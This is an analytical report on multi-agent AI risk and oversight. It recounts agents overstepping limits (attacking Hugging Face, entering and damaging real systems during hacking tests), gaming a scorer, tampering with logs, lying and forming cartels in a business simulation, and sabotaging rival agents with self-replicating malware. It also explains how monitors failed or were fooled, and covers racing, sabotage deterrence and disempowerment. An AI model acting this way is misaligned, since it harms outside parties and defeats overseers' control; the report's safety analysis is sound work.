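Sceptics question whether this is loyalty. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai suggests that models trained on human writing tend to protect others because people do. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thinks the more robust reading is that "models are just doing weird things". If the models are imitating people, different training or a different description of the situation might remove the behaviour. The effect of making shutdown seem routine is consistent with that. An alliance based on calculated advantage would probably be harder to break up.

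Agents can also resist correction as a group without any loyalty or agreement between them. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents which would each accept correction alone can become incorrigible together. In an invented example, a lone agent thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect 2. If it waits for a person who approves only good plans, it can expect 6, so it waits.

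Now suppose the agent has a competitor with the same choice. If one waits while the other goes ahead, the one that waits loses business worth 5 to the other.

| First agent's choice | If the competitor waits | If the competitor goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 6 | 1 |
| Go ahead | 7 | 2 |

Each agent gains by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 2 each instead of the 6 they could have had. People lose control of the agents because of this rivalry, without any collusion between them.

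### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, running each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it separate from the others. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it found four days later that its agents had probably been responsible.

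*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI. Critics complained that the company set very restrictive terms for the investigators' access. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

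About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

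Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that the agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck. Some justified continuing the attack by saying that their peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the message board without realizing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. The company had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this under normal safeguards.

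The 700 were about 58 per cent of the agents on the board, but agents that weren't on it might have been much less willing to join. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. It is also unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour, rather than just giving them an excuse for what they were already doing.

The 500 or so agents that stayed out of the attack matter just as much to whether AI systems will contain one another. At least one recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. The simple model counts every system that doesn't go rogue as a defender, which overstates the defence if most of them do nothing. If three of ten systems went rogue and six of the rest did nothing, a single defender would face three attackers.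 Agents instructed to watch for such behaviour and report it might have acted differently.

Most of the conditions that Drexler associates with collusion were present. The agents came from one company, could write to one another freely and had a lasting record of what others had done. Their large number would have made collusion harder only if the plot had needed all of them, and 700 were enough. The incident is therefore evidence against relying on numbers alone, and it fits his view that the arrangement of the systems matters.

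OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across separate test runs, though Anderson considers that case less serious.

Anderson also concludes that agents can go wrong together without sharing a lasting aim. A bad idea might spread from one agent to another, or something they all use, such as a company's code repository, might affect them all at once. The correlation r would then depend on how people connected the systems as well as on how developers trained them. Two systems that were nearly independent at the end of training could become highly correlated after a week on the same project.

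### Agents with incompatible tasks

Agents built on related models can also sabotage one another. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave several Claude agents slightly different tasks in the same code. For example, two agents had to convert the code into different programming languages. Anderson recounts that the agents tried to shut down their rivals and escalated to sabotage with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

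Neither task was harmful on its own, and the agents were doing what people had told them to, at least at first, so the conflict didn't require any of them to start with a hostile aim. Companies could easily create the same situation by accident if two departments gave incompatible instructions to agents that shared a system. Anyone hoping that AI systems would police one another would hardly want them to do it this way, because the malware could damage the work of everyone who relied on the code.

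The same agents can collude and fight at the same time. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds, but also formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training that prepared the model for business and taught it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that developers can influence how agents treat one another, though not that they can easily get the balance right.

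Anderson expects each kind of training to have a drawback. Training agents only to cooperate could make them follow a group into wrongdoing, and training them to compete could make them exploit others. Agents that learn to resist bad influences might also persist with their current task and become harder for people to correct. Adding an AI judge to penalize bad behaviour may not solve these problems, because agents that still benefit from the behaviour have a reason to hide it better, or even to collude to keep it from the judge.

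### What separates the cases

The outcomes varied with the agents' tasks, their origins and the contact between them.

| Case | Models | Tasks | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From one company | The same kind of test | Unauthorized message board | About 700 of 1,200 joined an attack |
| Anthropic's experiment | Claude agents | Incompatible | Shared code | Escalating sabotage |
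| Stuttgart and Oxford study | 17 models | Often none beyond looking around | Partners or strangers | More interference for partners |
| Trading experiment | Pairs from twelve models | Competing businesses | Email | Frequent false claims |

A common origin doesn't determine whether agents will cooperate. In each of the first two cases, the agents all came from a single company, yet one group worked together and the other fought. The obvious difference is that one Hugging Face attacker's success could help the rest, while in Anthropic's experiment the task meant that one agent's success was another's failure. This supports the view that even identical systems can have conflicting interests. But the two cases also differed in developer, safeguards and scale, so the comparison can't show that the task was the only cause.

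The evidence about prior contact is better, because the Stuttgart and Oxford researchers compared partners with strangers within one study. A more complete experiment would vary all three factors separately, testing the eight combinations of same or different weights, compatible or conflicting tasks, and partners or strangers. If partners still protected one another when they had different weights and conflicting tasks, neither shared design nor shared interest would easily explain it.

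How far this evidence applies to more capable systems depends on why the systems behaved as they did. Yudkowsky accepts that developers might get relatively weak systems not to cooperate, and his argument concerns systems that can predict one another far better than present ones can, so conflict among today's agents doesn't refute him. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents seem to have deferred to and imitated one another rather than negotiated over the future, so the attack doesn't confirm his view either.

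As agents become more capable, the groups they form may tend to have more ambitious goals. Anderson expects agents to seek help mainly when they are stuck, and more capable agents will get stuck only on the most ambitious goals. He calls the Hugging Face evidence for this mixed, because the agents there never seem to have pursued any goal beyond passing their test.

Anthropic also found that a coordinated group of agents discovered about as many software flaws as separate agents did with the same amount of computation. Anderson argues that a real attack would gain more from coordination, since many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent's discovery can help another complete its part. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with models from a different family. The Stuttgart and Oxford results also give a reason to choose monitors that haven't worked with the agents they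 may have to shut down.

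## How well people can oversee many systems at once

Any plan to keep AI agents apart, or to have some of them watch the others, still needs people to read the warnings, decide which ones matter and stop the agents concerned. A company can start another thousand agents in minutes, much faster than it can find as many skilled supervisors.

### More agents, the same number of people

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of escaping its limits, for example by entering a computer it has no permission to use. The company can expect three escapes a day. Its 50 reviewers can each check the daily records of 40 agents, or 2,000 in total. If they choose records at random and never overlook an escape in one they read, they will find one escape every five days on average.

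With N agents, a chance p of escape for each, and enough human attention to read H records a day, the reviewers find H × p escapes. They miss the rest:

Missed escapes per day = (N − H) × p

The number of escapes the reviewers find doesn't depend on the number of agents. If the company doubled its agents to 60,000, there would be six escapes a day, and the reviewers would still find one every five days.

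An AI monitor can help by flagging suspicious records. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 95 per cent of escapes and 2 per cent of harmless records, and that people read only what it flags.

| Agents | Escapes per day | Missed if people choose records at random | Missed if an AI monitor flags records first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| 300,000 | 30 | 29.8 | 20.5 |

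With 30,000 agents, the monitor flags about 600 records a day, which the reviewers can easily read. With 300,000 agents, it flags about 6,000 a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the reviewers read only a third of them.

These averages could hide a much worse pattern. If the 30,000 agents were copies that always failed together, they could average three escapes a day by all escaping on one day in 10,000. The reviewers would typically find nothing for decades and then face 30,000 escapes at once.

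Checking agents one at a time also misses harm that arises from their interactions. Ten agents form 45 pairs in which one agent could affect the other, and a thousand form almost 500,000.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for their developers, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models acted against real outside targets in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 simulations would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such case. The cases were hard to spot because the models were meant to be hacking, so ordinary monitoring tools flagged much of their legitimate work too. The rate is probably lower when agents do everyday work with their normal safeguards, but companies run far more agents that way.

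Software companies already have more AI output than people can check closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews) as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each had roughly doubled.

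| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits the assumption that human attention stays almost fixed as the volume grows. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and the company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes. But they warn that their measures would miss many defects, and sabotage that does nothing for months would be among them. They also studied only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too.

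### When AI systems do the checking

With 30,000 agents, the monitor in the example would still miss about 55 escapes a year. The company could add a second monitor that also misses 5 per cent. If the two monitors' errors were independent, only about three escapes a year would get past both. If the second monitor missed half of the escapes that the first one missed, about 27 would get past both, and if it missed all the same ones, all 55 would.

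The monitors also have to make different mistakes from the agents they check. AI judges tend to favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* how agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. They expect this even when a single organization controls all the agents.

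In a hacking test that accidentally had internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and its written reasoning repeatedly described everything around it as a simulation. Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the record of the test. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the incident because it accepted the argument that nothing was real. The company's live monitors did catch such behaviour reliably, and the filters on another of its models would have blocked it.

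A copy of a model can be a useful check on it if the copy hasn't followed the same line of reasoning, although it will still have any faults that lie in the weights. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from the same incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

Some of this work is far too large for people to do without AI. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 test records for similar incidents. The agent found three but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Reviewing those 9.2 million at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

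The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that Claude could recognize incidents of this kind. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so the search is weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that they might all fail to recognize.

### One testing firm, four developers

The Mythos 5 test was one of several that went wrong for similar reasons. Between late July and mid-September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests that should have involved only simulated targets.

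All four cases involved the testing company Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. OpenAI (2026) also traces its case to a misconfigured Irregular environment. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in a news report that Willison (2026) reproduced, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". For Google, the clearest confirmation comes from Irregular, which said the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

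| Developer | What its models did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | In four incidents, entered outside systems. One model deleted a real company's records, and 15 outside systems ran the package that Mythos 5 published |
| OpenAI | Entered a real website and used login details for it |
| Meta | Entered another organization's internal systems and made several changes |
| Google | Entered the systems of three companies, then stopped |

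Irregular invented a company name for one scenario without realizing that it matched a real internet domain. Irregular says the scenario affected several of its customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a case in which the fictional target shared its name with a real one. Separately trained models therefore made much the same mistake under similar conditions, though only in a small fraction of runs.

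Sources disagree about how much else the incidents had in common. Irregular traces them to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". If he is right, the problem was worse than Irregular suggests, because a fault in how a company sets up its tests can affect many scenarios.

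The systems didn't need to share weights or communicate for their controls to fail together. Anthropic found that each of its incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone. Someone who used models from all four developers to avoid depending on any one of them would still have depended on the same testing company.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also reduced their usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. With several layers of protection missing, the barrier between the test and the internet became much more important. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will all fail together once in a million times, but if a test removes two of them, the protection fails once in a hundred times.

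The last safeguard was the models' own behaviour, which was unreliable. Google's head of security engineering told Bloomberg that Google's model stopped in all three cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a target as a real company and attacked it anyway. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it usually continued when the company reran the test from earlier points.

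In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later decided that this judgement had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and Anthropic now calls their behaviour misaligned. So the shared testing environment gave the models the opportunity, but it doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

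### Finding the problem and stopping

Once the developers knew about the incidents, they regained control quickly. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. According to Anthropic, it found worrying records that day, stopped all its hacking evaluations at once and identified three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. Having several developers was an advantage here, because one developer's disclosure led another to find a fault that affected four of them.

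OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted its training and strengthened its security measures.

In a separate incident, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of a test that the UK's AI Security Institute began on 25 July. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. One OpenAI model had used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. A lapse by one system can therefore make it easier for another to go wrong, even if neither is trying to help the other.

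Finding the problems took much longer than stopping them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, and the company discovered it in August. Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular told Google about them in late July. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence, and a rogue system that did try to hide might have operated for longer. The quick response is therefore better evidence that people can stop a system than that they will detect it in time.

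A developer that runs all the copies of its model can stop them with one decision. If several developers' models have the same dangerous fault, each developer has to find it, take it seriously and stop its own model. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so in time, a single developer would prevent a catastrophe 90 per cent of the time. Five developers would all stop only 59 per cent of the time, so five would be worse than one if a single running system could cause a catastrophe. If it took three running systems, the five developers would prevent a catastrophe 99 per cent of the time, because at least three would almost always stop, leaving at most two running. The result depends on the tipping number, as it does with rogue systems, but here the count is of developers who fail to stop their models.

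Real developers don't decide independently. A warning from one may persuade the others, but each may also wait for the rest, because stopping alone would give competitors time to get ahead. They also judge the same events differently. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account within about a week of learning of the problem, but Google's incidents became public only in September, after a newspaper reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that its safety checks had worked as intended.

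Agreeing on a general slowdown has proved harder than fixing one test. The Business Times reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI support an industry-wide slowdown, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia are among those resisting new regulation. A single developer could stop without anyone's agreement, but if it decided wrongly, no other developer could choose differently.

### Evaluators inside the companies

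One way to make such decisions more reliable is to place outside experts, called embedded evaluators, inside AI companies. They can look at training, internal use and the company's own safety procedures instead of testing a finished model shortly before its release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage inside the company before release, and the danger may depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the Irregular incidents support it. Someone who examined only the finished models would have had no reason to check the tests' network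 connections.

Outside scrutiny has already helped in one case. Anthropic was gathering material for METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, when it found the records that its AI search had missed. Those records contained the fourth incident. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent METR investigation, initially for eight weeks.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its findings. The team has six researchers with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

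Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR may tell the public about the removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs permission to publish. METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access when the arrangement began.

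OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a different commitment, the White House accord it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The voluntary accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, which could mean much less than a team with an employee's access.

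Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

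Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. That would make evaluators less useful even if they had full access to the company's computers.

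Embedded evaluators don't remove the shortage of human attention. Six people can't read hundreds of millions of records, so they will have to sample them or have AI systems search them. They can still check whether the company's monitors work and whether its staff act on the warnings. But there are few qualified evaluators, and if every developer relies on the same ones, a problem those evaluators miss could go unnoticed everywhere, as it did when four developers relied on Irregular.

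## What can go wrong when every system obeys its owner

Suppose monitors and evaluators work so well that every AI system does what its owner tells it to. The owner is whoever decides what the system is for, such as a company, a government or a private person. The only remaining risk is then h, the chance that the owners cause a catastrophe. They might attack one another, neglect safety to stay ahead, use their systems to seize power, or hand those systems so many decisions that people no longer run anything important. Having more owners makes some of these dangers worse and others less likely.

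### Striking first

Herd expects the first AGI to follow orders, partly because the people who run AI projects like power and partly because obedience is probably easier to build than good values. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he argues that the AGI's owner could keep others from getting an obedient AGI only by sabotaging their projects and then watching the whole world for new ones. That might fail or start a nuclear war. If nobody tries it, more and more owners will end up in what Herd describes as a prisoner's dilemma, where whoever attacks first probably wins.

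In Herd's scenario, an aggressive owner tells a system to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and keep improving until it has a weapon that can break through everyone's defences. Herd thinks people could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences, "but not indefinitely". He notes that the nuclear standoff has held so far with only nine participants.

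Suppose each owner has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching an attack that nobody can stop. The chance of at least one attack in fifty years is then 36 per cent with nine owners and 99 per cent with a hundred.

After discussing the scenario with readers, Herd concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop it from spreading, even at great risk. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium and share AGI's benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the moratorium.

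### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also stop an attacker before its system was ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival neared dominance in AI, because it would be in danger whether or not the rival kept control of its system. It would therefore sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from starting one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

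In one account, a state trying to stop an AI project would escalate in steps. It would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly corrupt its training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's power and cooling, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

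Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last on its own. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because threats of sabotage deter only rational owners. Their plan therefore depends on there being few owners, as in Herd's case of a handful of governments. Rivals must also be able to find each other's projects, and a giant data centre is much easier to find than Herd's hidden factory.

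*Against racing to AGI* also argues that sabotage might slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently. It adds that if projects became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missile attacks would be the only option left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

States may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over research that looks harmless. A state might take that risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively, but it would then have very little time to check whether it was right.

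Mistakes are likely because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could each believe they were ahead, and that one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Under MAIM, a project can expect an attack if any rival finds it unacceptable, so extra owners make an unjustified attack more likely, even though they also make dominance harder to achieve. If each rival had an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 10 per cent with two rivals and 37 per cent with nine.

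### Racing

Deterrence is meant to stop one owner from getting far ahead, but owners who are close together can still race. Each owner decides how much time to spend making sure its system obeys, and an owner in a race may spend too little, so the assumption that every system obeys may not hold.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

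Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be any more careful than this:

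Leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Adding teams tends to reduce the lead, because the best two of ten random numbers are usually closer together than two random numbers on their own. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives, for an e no larger than μ:

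Average safety = μ/(e(n + 1)) × [1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n + 1)]

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of disaster. They all choose a safety level of μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. The next table compares the two situations for an enmity of 1. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping its precautions as it could from the largest possible difference in skill. When μ is 4, skill matters more.

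| Teams | Chance of disaster, μ = 1, capabilities unknown | μ = 1, all known | μ = 4, capabilities unknown | μ = 4, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 60% | 65% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in every column. It also rises when the teams know more about one another, a result that the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. When skill matters a great deal, two teams can both take full precautions if neither knows who is ahead, but if they learn that they are almost level, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay in front.

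Reducing enmity has the same effect as increasing the role of skill, because only the ratio of μ to e matters. When μ is 1, reducing e from 1 to 0.25 would give the same results as the μ = 4 columns. A windfall clause might reduce enmity. Firms would promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI, so that losing is less bad for them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the idea using the full-information version of the model.

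Later research supports the result about numbers more clearly than the one about knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. But it also describes work by Fudenberg and Koh, who find that two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can't respond if a rival breaks an agreement. Firms that have agreed to slow down need to see whether the others are doing so, which makes inspection much more useful to them than to teams in a one-off race.

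*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when they were losing. This is weak evidence about companies that could harm everyone, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race in which players' choices endangered only themselves.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first AI built determines the whole outcome. If the other teams had comparable systems and could contain an accident, the winner's carelessness would do less damage than the table suggests.

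### Misuse and seizure of power

A system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to someone who wants to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that some of the main methods for reducing misalignment therefore raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, which is closer to obedience than to having aims compatible with everyone's interests. A would-be dictator could do little with a powerful system that kept pursuing other goals, because carrying out a long plan requires a system that follows instructions.

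One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes the model more helpful, including to someone asking for dangerous information, although developers also use it to teach the model to refuse such requests. Another is representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity and can make the model more honest or more deceptive.

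How easily people can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can use it can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its safeguards. Retraining it with new feedback requires permission to fine-tune it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Designers can do all three, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misuse by designers is the most straightforward case. A government could force designers to help. Someone who stole the weights could also use all three methods, as could anyone if the developer published the weights.

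The trade-off is especially clear for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. If an owner can change the system's goals when they turn out to be wrong, a new owner can change them too. A system that defended its original goals might refuse to help a tyrant, but it might also refuse to let engineers fix a serious mistake.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match only its owner's present goals, from dynamic alignment, where the system's goals change with the owner's. A statically aligned system can become misaligned when its owner's goals change. Dynamic alignment avoids this but allows more elaborate misuse, because the owner can rely on the system throughout a long plan.

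Developers could try to avoid this trade-off by aligning a system with everybody's interests instead of its owner's, though anyone able to retrain it could undo this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend measures that probably reduce both risks, such as slowing races, requiring outsiders to assess systems before release, and checking customers' identities. They acknowledge that their argument is speculative and covers only a few methods. But it does show that if developers succeeded in making systems obey their owners, people would need some other protection from those owners.

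Rival owners could provide that protection if they could stop one another. Suppose each owner has an independent 10 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and a sole owner who tries always succeeds. With five owners, the chance that at least one tries is 41 per cent, so five are safer than one only if the others defeat such attempts at least 76 per cent of the time. With twenty owners, the required rate rises to 89 per cent.

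### When people no longer decide

People could lose control of their future even if every owner meant well. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has told stories of multipolar failure in which companies automate their management step by step, because those that do make more money. The companies trade with one another in ways their own boards can no longer follow. By the time people realize the economy isn't serving them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. The flash economy is a much faster version of the same process.

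*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a more general argument. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, but also simply by taking part in them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, even if the law stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence this way without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system.

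Competition can produce this result even if no company changes its policy. Suppose that companies where people approve every important decision start with 95 per cent of the economy and grow by 2 per cent a year, while fully automated companies start with 5 per cent and grow by 10 per cent. After thirty years, the automated companies have about a third of the economy, and after fifty years they have 70 per cent. Every system has obeyed its owner, and most owners may have wanted to keep people in charge.

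*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk that no single system causes. Much of the work to prevent it would therefore have to happen after AI systems are released, by managing how society uses them and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by reducing demand for what automated companies sell, or by bringing to power a government that restricted those companies. People would then have a chance to change course, though perhaps only after great hardship.

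A single owner would face much less of this competitive pressure. It could keep people in important jobs without losing business to a rival. It could also remove them, and they would have no other employer or supplier to turn to.

### One project or several

Forethought, which tentatively opposed a single Western AGI project, doubts that merging competing projects would do much to end a race. Regulation could restrain several Western projects without a merger, and teams inside a merged project might still compete. Pooling Western computing power might increase the lead over China and so allow more caution, as a larger Δ does in the race model. But China might respond by merging its own projects, which could leave the lead unchanged or smaller.

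Having a single project would also have an uncertain effect on security. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew very large, it would have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is still that it would concentrate power. Someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to a particular person, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. Everyone else would have worse access to advanced AI, and the project would probably work more closely with the US government. Rules could limit the project's power, but it could abandon them more easily than a project with rivals could escape competition. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

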